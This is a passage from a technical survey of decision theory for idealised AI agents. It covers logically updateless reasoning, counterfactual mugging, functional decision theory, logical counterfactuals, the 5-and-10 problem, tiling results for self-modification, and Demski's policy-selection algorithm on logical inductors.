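Garrabrant compares this to a person directing an AI more capable than they are. An agent is reflectively stable if it has no reason to replace its own way of deciding, which requires that its earlier and later selves never want different things. Garrabrant thinks this takes a single centre of control for the agent's whole life, simple enough for the early self to follow. The late self must keep serving that centre, using abilities the early self never had.

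Slepnev's AI avoided this problem because it knew the terms of the mugging in advance and had only one bit to pass on. It could not have done the same for an offer that makes sense only after years of further mathematics.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) makes part of the difficulty precise. A policy needs a list of possible observations to respond to, and thinking does not supply one. A reasoner's knowledge includes how far it has got with each inference, so the paper treats its whole belief state as the observation. At any time, a logical inductor has priced only finitely many statements, and a sentence listing all these prices is far longer than any statement it has priced. The inductor therefore has no meaningful probabilities for its possible future belief states, which UDT needs to compare policies.

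Demski and colleagues report an unpublished remedy by Sam Eisenstat, which adds rules for the long sentences. Today's probability for a statement, conditional on tomorrow's price list being Q, must equal the statement's price in Q. Today's price must also equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by their probabilities. The inductor's revisions then look like ordinary updating on an observation. However, an inductor that assigns probability one to its prices never changing also obeys the rules, and it assigns probability zero to every change that actually occurs. Demski and colleagues therefore think further rules are needed.

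### Where the gains go

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski distinguishes ASP from the mugging by who benefits. ASP is a case of "all-upside" updatelessness, because the agent that decides from its earlier point of view gets the million itself. The mugging is "mixed-upside", because the gains go to possible selves that the agent no longer believes in by the time it decides.

A commenter objected that the gains in ASP also go to a different possible self, because an agent that has found the box empty gains nothing by leaving the $1,000. The commenter thought ASP differs from counterfactual mugging because an agent in ASP can make its own situation impossible. If it would take only that box even after finding it empty, the predictor will not have left it empty. By contrast, the person Omega asks for money still exists after paying and is $100 poorer. Demski agreed, and added that a commitment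 is certain to be an improvement in an all-upside case but is a gamble in a mixed-upside case.

The payoffs bear this out. In ASP, a policy of one-boxing that the predictor can foresee beats a policy of two-boxing, and no probability enters the comparison. In the mugging, let q be the early probability that the digit falls on the losing side. Paying is then worth

(1 − q) × $10,000 − q × $100 = $10,000 − q × $10,100,

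which is positive only if q is below 100/101, or about 99%.

In some counterfactual muggings, too, paying leaves you better off whichever way the coin lands. Suppose Omega asks for $100 on either heads or tails, and afterwards gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 on either result, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. You can prefer paying without knowing the odds or caring about a world that never happened.

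The distinction makes little practical difference with a physical coin, because everyone agrees on the odds before the toss. With a mathematical fact, it is unclear which earlier state of ignorance the odds should come from, so a policy that is better at any odds is easier to justify. Demski suggests that an agent might use a dependable method for the all-upside cases and a rougher one, with weaker guarantees, for the others.

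### How much to forget

Demski illustrates the difficulty with a mugging that depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. An agent that forgets all its mathematics can't understand the offer, and one that remembers everything refuses to pay. An agent between these extremes has to decide how many rules of thumb about primes to use.

The choice can reverse the decision more than once. Suppose the number has 100 digits and is in fact composite, which is the case in which Omega collects the $100. About one number in 230 of that size is prime. If the agent notices that the number is odd, the chance that it is prime doubles, because this rules out half the candidates but no primes. If the agent then adds up the digits and finds that the number isn't divisible by three, the chance rises by a further 50%. A computer could run a full test in a fraction of a second and find that the number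 is composite.

| What the agent takes into account | Chance that the number is prime | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Its size | 1 in 230 | −$56 |
| Its size, and that it is odd | 1 in 115 | −$12 |
| Also that it isn't divisible by three | 1 in 77 | +$32 |
| A full test | 0 | −$100 |

An agent that stops at the first or second line refuses, because q is still above 99%. One that stops at the third line pays, and one that stops at the fourth refuses. Nothing about primes makes any of these lines the right place to stop.

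### A coin too hard to compute

If the coin were too hard for the agent to compute, the agent would have no result to forget. In the comments under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Slepnev tested that case with a proof-based agent. The agent searches through short proofs, and Omega searches through medium-length proofs, which are long enough to write out everything the agent does. Only a long proof can determine how the coin lands. Omega gives the agent $10,000 if the coin lands on the winning side and Omega has found a medium-length proof of "if the coin is on the losing side, the agent pays". For each act, the agent looks for short proofs of the payoff on each side of the coin and adds the two payoffs. It then picks the act with the larger total.

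1. Omega can write out the agent's run, so there is a short proof that paying brings −$100 on one side and $10,000 on the other, a total of $9,900.
2. Refusing could do better only if Omega rewarded an agent that refuses. For that, Omega would need a medium proof of "if the coin is on the losing side, the agent pays".
3. If the agent refuses, there is also a medium proof that it doesn't pay. The two proofs together show that the coin is not on the losing side. But no medium proof can settle the coin, so this is impossible.
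4. The agent therefore finds no better total for refusing, and pays.

Slepnev saw a serious flaw in this result. Step 3 relies on the coin being hard, which the agent doesn't know. For all the agent can tell, a medium proof might show that the coin is on the winning side. "If the coin is on the losing side, the agent pays" would then be true of every agent, because its first half is false, and Omega would also reward agents that refuse to pay. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that no such medium proof exists. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, this would also prove that the agent's own system has no contradiction of medium length, which short proofs can't do. The agent pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. Slepnev concluded that an agent too weak to compute the coin is also too weak to prove that the coin is hard, and he expected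 logical inductors to have the same trouble.

Demski replied that an agent can guess that a coin is hard, either from experience or from the kind of assumption that cryptographers make. If it has no basis for guessing, it is right to allow for the possibility that the coin is easy. Proof search can't express such guesses, because a statement is either proved within the budget or it isn't, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes in discussing programs that cooperate when they can prove that their opponent will. A logical inductor can assign "this coin is hard" a probability between 0 and 1.

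The agent should pay if it gives even a little more than a 1% chance to the coin being too hard for Omega. Suppose it thinks each side of the coin equally likely, and let r be its probability that Omega's search would settle a coin on the winning side and so reward everyone. Paying is worth $4,950, as before, and refusing is worth r × $5,000, so the agent should pay unless r is above 99%. Slepnev conceded that inductors might quickly become confident about whether Omega could settle the coin. He suggested that an agent could then spend a short, fixed time choosing a program and run it from then on, although Demski warned that an inductor's early beliefs might lead to a terrible choice.

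### Whose ignorance counts

In the same discussion, a commenter argued that the agent should take its odds from Omega's own beliefs about mathematics. Suppose Omega asks for $1 and tells you that you would have received $100 if the second prime number had been 4. The commenter's first thought was that your knowledge of primes doesn't matter, and that you should ask how Omega chose that statement.

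Demski disagreed, arguing that the purpose of being updateless is to act as your earlier self would have wanted, judging by its own prior. You shouldn't give up $10 in the real world for $1,000,000 in a world you always thought incredibly unlikely, just because Omega thought it likely. If Omega simulates you with a different prior, it is editing your mind, and no decision procedure can do well against someone who can do that at will.

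The commenter gave up the example but still held that you should refuse to pay if Omega searches for complicated falsehoods and makes the reward depend on them, however unsure you are about each statement. Demski added that if Omega is equally likely to pick true and false sentences, paying might be part of a policy that does well on average, even when the sentence at hand is a plain contradiction.

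The agent's own probabilities therefore set the odds, but they must account for how Omega chose the statement. Suppose Omega chose it fairly with probability f, and otherwise chose one on which the agent was bound to lose. Then q is 1 − f/2, and paying is worthwhile if f is above about 2%. If Omega instead picks the position of the digit at random and asks what the agent would have done at another position, where the digit is even, the agent doesn't need a logical prior, because it could know every digit of pi and still have been unsure which position would come up.

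The agent also needs to know what Omega holds fixed when it considers the other outcome of the coin. Demski and colleagues show this with an ordinary coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. Omega asks for $10 on heads and may give $100 on tails, so paying is worthwhile if the chance of heads is below 10/11. The agent sees some demonstration flips before the toss that counts.

In one version, Omega asks what you would have done after seeing exactly those flips. You should then use them to estimate the coin's bias. After ten heads in a row, the chance of another is 11/12, so you should refuse to pay. In the other version, Omega averages over all the flips you might have seen. UDT then pays whatever the flips were, because tails had a chance of one half before the flips, and paying after any particular sequence raises the expected reward on tails by more than it costs on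 heads.

If mathematics works the same way, an agent should use every result that Omega leaves in place when Omega imagines the other outcome. If Omega imagines that the 100-digit number is prime but still odd and not divisible by three, the agent should use both facts and pay. This rule would be a principled answer to how much to forget, and it would limit the harm from an inductor's poor early beliefs. Demski and colleagues have not yet found conditions under which an inductor would reason this way. The rule also requires that Omega can change one mathematical fact and leave others alone.

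### Doubts from universal inductors

Garrabrant tried to make a logically updateless agent from a universal inductor, which assigns probabilities to infinite strings of bits and is roughly a logical inductor that has been given no theorems. In *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, the agent uses these probabilities to choose a policy, and a separate process then supplies logical facts for the policy to respond to. The inductor was supposed to assign uncertain probabilities to the digits of pi because it had been given no mathematics. But a short program can print pi, while a string that matches pi for many digits and then differs needs a longer one. A powerful universal inductor that is given the beginning of pi therefore assigns high probability to the correct later digits. Garrabrant concluded that universal inductors model uncertainty about which theory holds,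 which is different from uncertainty about the results of computations.

Such an agent would do very well in muggings. When the digit is on the losing side, its q is above 99% and it refuses to pay. When the digit is on the winning side, it is almost sure that Omega will never ask for the money, so it expects to lose almost nothing by adopting a policy of paying, and it collects $10,000. The agent does well because it effectively knows the digit from the start, whereas the logical mugging was meant for digits that the agent cannot predict when it chooses its policy. Its success therefore does not show that agents never need to care about mathematically impossible worlds.

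A more damaging doubt is whether Omega can fairly predict what the agent would do if the digit were different. To make this prediction, Omega has to alter the agent's calculation of the digit. An inductor contains a huge number of traders, which compute pi in many ways, including by approximation, in encrypted form and with checks against tampering. To alter all their results, Omega would have to change the mathematics they use, then whatever depends on that, and eventually all of mathematics. If it changes only the calculations it recognises, its prediction will depend on how the agent's traders happen to work. Omega might then reward only one of two agents that would make the same choice in reality, because one accepts the altered digit in the simulation and the other does not. That makes the problem unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, because the payoff depends on how the agent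 reaches its decision.

The logical mugging doesn't have to involve tampering, however. Suppose that nobody can learn anything about the digit today, but everyone will be able to compute it tomorrow. Today, Omega estimates the probability that you will pay $1 tomorrow if the digit is odd. Tomorrow, if the digit is even, Omega gives you $10 with that probability. If it is odd, you may pay $1 or refuse. If Omega can foresee that you will pay, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4.50 today. Omega knows no more about the digit than you do when it makes its prediction, so it doesn't have to simulate false mathematics. The doubts apply to muggings in which Omega already knows the digit, but not to this version.

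### Reflective stability as a reason to pay

The main argument for paying Omega is that an agent that refuses to pay wouldn't keep its decision theory. In his first comment on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Slepnev argued that if you offer an agent the chance to turn itself today into one that will pay tomorrow, ordinary expected utility tells it to accept. He thought it a waste of time to study decision theories that an AI would want to replace.

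The argument from stability gives an agent a reason to be updateless only about facts it doesn't yet know when it rewrites itself. An agent that computed the digit last year has a q close to one and gains nothing by becoming an agent that pays on that digit, so stability gives it no reason to act as if it still didn't know the digit.

The argument also assumes that an updateless agent would choose not to modify itself. Nobody had published a proof of this before Demski and colleagues sketched several. They say a property "tiles" if an agent with that property has no motive to change it. They treat self-modification as a special kind of action that determines how the agent responds to other observations.

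An agent using the later form of UDT, which chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself if its utility depends only on outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and is therefore worth just as much. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one calculation at the start, so its earlier selves never have to trust its later ones. A realistic agent has to do new thinking in each situation, so its earlier selves must trust its later ones without knowing what they will decide.

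Dai's original version of UDT is closer to this, because it chooses the action for each observation separately, while still using the prior to evaluate it. But it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which one it pressed, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the probability that its other choice is red is more than two-thirds, it presses red. An agent that foresaw this would want to modify itself.

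One of the theorems simply assumes that such traps are absent, which Demski and colleagues themselves call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". Their most detailed result replaces it with five conditions:

- A self-modification fixes the response to only one other observation, and that response is not itself a self-modification.
- Forcing a response by self-modification is worth exactly as much as giving that response anyway.
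- The agent knows that its other choices will follow UDT, though not what they will be.
- The action that looks best for one observation on its own is also the best when the agent plans it jointly with its response to another.
- The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the second choice to that joint planning as it would by naming the best pair of actions now.

Suppose the agent considers an action that also forces a particular response later. By the second condition, this is worth the same as taking the two actions without any self-modification, so it can't beat the best available pair. By the other conditions, the agent expects to do as well as the best pair if it leaves the later choice to its later self, so it gains nothing by forcing the response.

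The last condition is the most demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The proof also requires an agent with accurate probabilities about its own probabilities. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes that condition by allowing a shortfall that averages out to zero as the agent learns. It also collects the proof's uses of logical omniscience into one condition on the inductor.

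These theorems give only limited support for paying in the logical mugging. They all assume some form of fairness, so they don't apply to an Omega whose prediction depends on how the agent calculates pi. The 2025 proofs also assume a coherent prior. An inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent that kept acting on them would be stable but not necessarily sensible.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) presses this last point against UDT in general. Suppose Omega asks a UDT agent for another $100 every week, forever, because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, the agent would have received $10,000 every week. The expected value calculation comes out as it did the first time, so the agent keeps paying, and after two years it has paid more than $10,000. If Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, it is even harder to believe that the agent's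 counterpart in the other outcome deserves the money.

The prior can also make UDT refuse to pay. Imagine an agent that initially gives itself an even chance of living in Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone who would act on updated beliefs. If the reward is larger than the $4,950 at stake in the mugging, the agent refuses Omega on Earth, even after it has seen that there are no lizards. This is another form of No-mega, and a broad prior will include many such worlds. But an agent needs a broad prior to learn which world it is in. Demski therefore doubts that UDT with a broad prior would be stable. If people can see that the agent fails to learn, the agent can see it too, and may modify itself for that reason.

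A defender of UDT can answer that a UDT agent departs from the best action in its actual situation only when its prior gives it a good reason. Demski replies that such a reason is good only if the prior deserves trust. Suppose we could build a UDT agent with exactly our values, but had only narrowed our own prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster. We would want the agent to find out which prior was ours and update on the answer.

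Demski's preferred compromise, *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, lets an agent change its probabilities in some ways without fully updating on evidence, according to the entry Demski revised in May 2026. In one version, the agent acts on beliefs that lag behind what it knows but keep moving forward. It would pay Omega on a fresh coin but eventually stop paying on an old one. Such an agent is not fully stable, since its earlier self might prefer to prevent some of the later changes. Refusing to update also causes problems in bargaining, where two agents may each rush to commit themselves before learning about the other.

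## Reasoning about what would follow if the agent's algorithm gave another output

Updateless decision theory (UDT) scores each policy by what would happen if the agent's program implemented it, but Wei Dai left open how an agent could work that out. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, partly answers this. While a CDT agent asks what would happen if it performed a different act, an FDT agent asks what would happen if its decision function, the rule that turns its beliefs and goals into a choice, had a different output. A predictor who works out that function would then have made a different prediction. Claims about what would be true if a fixed computation had a different output are called logical counterfactuals.

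### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the theory with a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you promise to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make you pay once you arrive, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. You reach the city and must decide whether to pay.

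CDT and EDT both advise against paying, because you are already safe and would only lose $1,000. But people who know they will reason this way can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will usually leave them in the desert.

FDT recommends paying, and a diagram can show why. Its nodes are facts, with an arrow from each fact to the facts that depend on it. One node is your decision function's output for the situation "I am in the city and she wants her money". An arrow runs from that output to your act, and another to the driver's judgement of you, which determines whether she rescues you. An agent evaluates an option by setting one node and recalculating everything downstream of it.

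| Node | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Output of your decision function | Stays as it was | Set by the agent |
| Driver's judgement | Stays as it was | Changes |
| Rescue | Stays as it was | Changes |
| Your act in the city | Set by the agent | Changes |
| Payoff | Changes | Changes |

If the output is "pay", the driver rescues you with probability 0.99, and your average loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. If it is "refuse", she rescues you with probability 0.01, and your average loss is $990,000.

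The driver predicted your choice by working out what your decision function would return. A function returns the same output whenever anyone evaluates it, so her prediction depends on that output even though she made it before you acted. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

An FDT agent also treats its observations differently. Let V be the payoff, x what the agent has observed, and do(...) the operation of setting a node:

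- CDT maximises E(V | do(act = a), observations = x).
- FDT maximises E(V | do(FDT(x) = a)).

In the second formula, x only picks out which output to set. The agent doesn't condition on being in the city, so it can still count the cases in which the driver leaves it behind.

Generalised generalised thirding (GGT) didn't explain which dependences should count, and FDT does. A prediction depends on your decision function because the predictor represents it. A lesion that causes both smoking and cancer doesn't represent anything, so an FDT agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction by pointing out that a CDT agent would gladly bind itself to one-boxing before the predictor made her prediction, but would see no point in binding itself not to smoke.

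A predictor's message can depend both on your choice and on facts your choice doesn't affect. Suppose a house may have termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether it does sends the owner a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the owner will pay her $1,000 on receiving the letter, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. EDT recommends paying, since recipients who pay have no termites. An FDT agent refuses. Soares explains in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (MIRI, 2017) that the owner's choice affects whether the letter comes, not whether the house has termites. If t is the chance of termites, a policy of paying has an expected cost of t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000, while a policy of refusing has an expected cost of t × $1,000,000.

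### Supposing something impossible

If the decision function returns "pay", then "it returns 'refuse'" is mathematically false, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operation that takes any mathematical sentence and gives the probabilities that would hold if that sentence were true, but they don't know how to define one. They assume instead that someone gives the agent the diagram. They say that working out such diagrams from evidence may be the largest open problem for FDT.

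In the Oxford thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett uses the logical point to object that an FDT agent could prove that any act it won't take would have an arbitrarily high payoff, and so could justify taking it. This would defeat FDT if the agent had to accept every provable consequence of its supposition. The diagram prevents this by letting a change spread only along the arrows, but the quality of the theory's advice then depends on the arrows being right.

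Soares replies that any deterministic agent has to imagine impossibilities, because it considers several acts and will perform only one, so the question is which impossibilities it should imagine. CDT agents do this too. In the problem that *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) is named after, Death is coming for you tomorrow and has already predicted which city you will be in. A CDT agent that expects to stay in Damascus imagines escaping by going to Aleppo, although it knows that Death would have predicted that.

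We seem able to tell good suppositions of this kind from bad ones. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives the example of P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. We can explain how internet encryption would fail if P = NP were true, and the explanation would still seem right after someone had proved P = NP false. But such examples don't provide the rule an agent would need to tell good suppositions from bad ones.

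The agent also needs to know which computations count as its own. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its algorithm in another programming language, or in deliberately scrambled code. Finding every exact copy would not be enough. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. An agent whose diagram links only exact copies would miss this connection and defect.

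Near-copies may be the usual case. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and that two agents will rarely approximate it in exactly the same way. Their approximations are then separate nodes, both downstream of the ideal theory. Setting one node leaves the other unchanged, so each agent defects.

An agent could still cooperate if it thought the two approximations might be identical. With the payoffs above, let r be the probability that the other player's output is the same node as its own, and suppose that otherwise the two are independent. Cooperating gains 1 in the first case and loses 1 in the second, so it is better only if r is above one half. The post argues that the real probability is far too low, and prefers conditional probabilities, under which the agent's own cooperation is evidence that a similar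 agent will cooperate. (Some people think that conditioning from an early enough state makes logical counterfactuals unnecessary.)

### A proof that makes itself true

Proof-based agents seem to do without a diagram, because a proof takes account of every copy and predictor without the agent having to find them. But "if" statements that are true only because their first half is false can mislead such agents, as the 5-and-10 problem shows. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It first searches for a proof of this statement, S:

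*If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0.*

If it finds a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

1. The agent's proof system can reason about this program. It can show that if S has a proof, the agent takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It never takes the $10, so the second half is true as well.
3. The system has therefore proved "if S is provable, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, it also proves S.
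4. If the search is long enough, the agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

Every statement proved is true, but the one that leads the agent to reject the $10 is true only because the agent rejects the $10.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a search in which a spurious proof can't make the agent accept a lower payoff. Like LaVictoire's agents, the agent first looks for a proof that some act brings the best payoff, then works down to lower payoffs. If its proof system could prove that it won't take some act, it could also prove that the act brings the best payoff. The agent would then either take that act, contradicting the first proof, or take another act that it had proved brings the same payoff.

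This protects the agent only when it reasons about itself. Suppose we use the same search to find the best act for a program that always chooses the option with the lowest of three payoffs. The program provably never chooses the middle option, so there is a proof that choosing it would bring the highest payoff. If the search considers the middle option before the highest one, it will select the middle option.

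### Whether the supposition has to be impossible

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) asks why the agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who pays the driver". Even if this is false, it is not impossible, because some possible agents are of that kind.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), largely agrees. "My decision algorithm" can mean whichever algorithm I use, or the particular one I do use. On the first reading, its output could have been different because I could have had a different algorithm, and FDT still recommends one-boxing. This reading suits most people, because they don't know what their algorithm is. But a program that can read its own source code may hold fixed that it runs that code, and then supposing that its output is different is again supposing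 something impossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered letting the agent imagine that it uses another function. They objected that the predictor predicts the actual function, so the agent would also have to imagine that everyone who predicts that function gets a result the function doesn't give. The objection is weaker for the driver, who judges the person in front of her and would have judged a different person differently through ordinary causes. It is stronger for a twin who happens to run your program on a distant planet, because the twin would have been the same even if you had been someone else. Barnett responds by holding fixed that you and your twin use the same function, whichever it is. This removes the impossibility, but someone still has to decide what varies with what.

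Schwarz also worries that supposing something impossible would make an agent's probabilities inconsistent, because an agent that is certain of basic arithmetic is certain of facts that rule the supposition out. Kocurek replies that the agent can reinterpret the terms in which it states the supposition, while we still use ordinary logic to state the laws of probability. He admits that which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on the context. Schwarz also asks whether the agent may suppose that FDT gives a different output in this problem while its outputs in all other problems stay the same. If not, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

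In Schwarz's example about having children, supposing that your algorithm gave another output can also change your father's choice. Having a child would make your life miserable, but your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having the child. Commenters objected that your father can't have faced quite the same choice, or that the example needs an endless line of ancestors. Schwarz replied that you need only have reason to believe he faced the same choice. If you suppose only that you are a different kind of agent, your father's choice stays fixed and you choose to remain childless, but you may also lose the reason to cooperate with a distant twin.

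Schwarz finds some of FDT's advice insane in any case, and thinks you should pay a blackmailer who could ruin you and wants only $1, even if people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. One commenter pointed out that FDT recommends paying if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. Suppose exposure would cost you $100,000, and the blackmailer always approaches people who would pay but approaches people who would refuse with probability e. A policy of refusing then has an expected cost of e × $100,000 and a policy of paying costs $1, so FDT recommends refusing only if e is below 1 in 100,000. Schwarz replied that a blackmailer could be that reliable. A defender of FDT has to accept that the rare victim of such a blackmailer should choose ruin, and can reply only that hardly anyone with this policy will face the choice.

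### Forgetting what is downstream

*Operationalizing FDT*, a post from March 2026, defines the operation of setting an output more exactly. In CDT, the agent cuts the links into the action node and conditions on the chosen act. Everything downstream of the act is still in the future, so the agent can't have observed it. With logical dependence, the agent may already have observed something downstream of its output, as when the hitchhiker sees that they are in the city.

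The post assigns rescue a value of 1,000 and the payment a cost of 1. If the hitchhiker forgets being in the city, outputting "pay" is worth 999 and outputting "refuse" is worth 0. If the hitchhiker keeps that observation, refusing is worth 1,000 and paying is worth 999. An FDT agent therefore has to forget the downstream nodes to pay without having made a commitment. It is less clear whether the agent should also cut the incoming links.

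| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming links | Refuses the driver | Pays the driver |
| Keep incoming links | Refuses the driver (this is EDT) | Pays the driver |

The two options in the right-hand column lead to different actions in a logical version of the termite letter. Early in life, you find a proof that either you will die soon or you will burn $10, but not both. Burning the money doesn't affect whether you die soon. An agent that keeps the incoming links burns the $10, and one that cuts them doesn't.

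The post recommends starting the diagram with an intuitive guess about which mathematical facts depend on which. The agent then checks whether its probabilities fit, since a diagram implies that some facts are independent given certain others. If the agent already knows the facts, it could use its beliefs from before it knew them, such as those of a logical inductor at an earlier stage. Alternatively, it could treat two facts as related if their proofs can share steps, making a proof of both shorter than two separate proofs. The post acknowledges that a full formalisation would have to do without the initial guess.

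This version of FDT doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. The digit doesn't depend on the agent's choice, so the agent has no reason to act as if it didn't know it.

### Averaging over a series of problems

Demski had identified the same limit in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*. A trustworthy theory of logical counterfactuals would, by assumption, solve the 5-and-10 problem, because it would rank the $10 below the $5 only if the $10 really were worse. But it would not make an agent pay Omega, since a correct theory would not imply that paying could change the parity of a digit.

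Demski therefore uses the counterfactuals to evaluate strategies over a series of problems, such as muggings on successive digits of pi. In each problem, the agent works out what each strategy on a finite list would have earned on average so far. It keeps its current strategy unless another strategy's average is higher by more than a small margin. If half the digits are on the losing side, always paying averages $4,950 and always refusing averages $0, so the agent learns to pay. Demski proves that the agent's long-run average is at most that margin below the best on the list, provided that the averages converge and the effects of early mistakes eventually fade.

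The result depends on the choice of series. If the series contains only the digits on which Omega collects, paying yields an average of −$100 and the agent refuses, though each mugging is the same as before. The series plays the role of a prior in UDT, and Demski has no general rule for choosing it. In the comments, Demski says the averaging is like pretending not to know which problem in the series one is facing. An agent can pretend this without treating any mathematical fact as uncertain.

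### A prediction the agent has already worked out

In agent simulates predictor (ASP), the agent has run the predictor and found that it predicts two-boxing. If the diagram has an arrow from the agent's output to the prediction, then under the rule in *Operationalizing FDT*, the agent forgets this result. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so the agent takes one box. Unlike in the mugging, the agent needs no logical prior.

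But it isn't obvious which way the arrow should point. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* suggests, as a rough intuition, that one mathematical fact causes another if you use the first to prove the second. In ASP, the predictor uses facts about the agent's program to reach its prediction, and the agent uses the prediction to reach its choice. The diagrams don't allow arrows to form a loop. If the arrow runs from the prediction to the output, setting the output cuts the arrow and leaves the prediction unchanged, so the agent takes both boxes.

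There is a good case for the arrow that favours one-boxing, which runs from the agent's choice to the prediction. The predictor reasons about the agent, as Dai observed. The UDT agent in ASP takes both boxes whichever prediction it finds, so its choice doesn't depend on the prediction, even though it calculates the prediction while deciding.

The agent must then forget what the predictor's code outputs but remember that the output tends to match its own choice. This is difficult because the agent still has the code, from which the output follows. *Operationalizing FDT* raises this difficulty but has only rough suggestions, such as returning to an earlier state or erasing particular arguments.

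Proof-based agents have no such rule. The agent that runs the predictor proves "if I take one box, I get $0" from the contents of the box, and this conclusion would hold even if the agent did take one box. Unlike the proof that leads the 5-and-10 agent to reject the $10, this one isn't spurious, so removing spurious proofs doesn't help in ASP.

Schwarz's kind of supposition doesn't require this forgetting. The predictor reads the agent's source code, so if the agent had been a different program, the predictor would have read different code. In *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Taylor proposes a version in which the agent imagines that its code varies with its policy. The agent accepts whatever it has proved about each program, but doesn't update on its observations. In ASP, the answer then depends on which program the agent imagines, since the predictor can predict a one-line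 program that takes one box, but perhaps not a program that runs the predictor first.

An FDT agent has the same problem. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty unless it finds a quick argument that the agent will take one box. Let q be the probability that it can find one if the agent's reasoning ends in one-boxing. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000, so the agent takes one box if q is above 1 in 1,000. If the predictor can't find such an argument, the agent's own calculation has already shown that the box is empty. The agent sets that result aside, takes one box and gets nothing, while an agent that used the result would have left with $1,000.

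## Choosing a policy before the mathematics is known

A weak predictor can foresee a choice only if a short calculation leads to it. An agent can ensure this by settling the important part of its choice early, before it has worked out the prediction, and using the rest of its computing time to carry it out. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (writing as abramdemski, 2017) turned this idea into an algorithm that runs on a logical inductor. The algorithm addresses two obstacles that *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* credits to Garrabrant: an agent with a logical inductor has to reason sensibly about acts it doesn't take, and it has to be logically updateless. Demski thought the algorithm solved more problems at once than any comparable trick, but called it "just a dirty trick" because it works only if the agent chooses at the right moment, and the algorithm includes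 no way to find that moment.

### Picking a program early

The agent faces a series of decision problems numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In problem n it can run its inductor for n stages before it acts, and it cares only about its payoff in that problem. Let f(n) be a much smaller number than n, such as its logarithm. The agent then does the following:

1. It runs the inductor to stage f(n).
2. For each program on a finite list, it uses the prices at that stage to estimate its payoff if it adopts that program.
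3. It adopts the program with the highest estimate, except that it occasionally adopts one at random.
4. It runs the inductor on to stage n and hands the new prices to the program, which computes an act from them.

A program can be as simple as "take one box", or it can be "take whichever act looks best at the latest prices", which makes the agent an ordinary maximiser. The early stage can therefore leave a decision to later, better beliefs, as it should when someone offers a straight bet on a digit of pi. *Predictable Exploration*, a forerunner of the proposal, suggests that policies about a few key beliefs may be enough, but doesn't settle which ones.

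At stage f(n) the inductor may not yet have a price for any statement about problem n, since n itself can be too long to write down. The agent therefore considers an unspecified problem x with the same early stage. With m = f(n), it looks for the program p that maximises

E_m(U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p),

where E_m is the expected value at the prices of stage m and U(x) is the payoff in problem x. The program can find out later which problem it is in.

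The random choices in step 3 give the inductor evidence about programs that the agent would otherwise never adopt. In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent might start out believing that taking the $10 would leave it worse off, and it could go on believing this forever if it never explored. Exploration eventually makes it take the $10, and the traders who bet on the false belief lose money.

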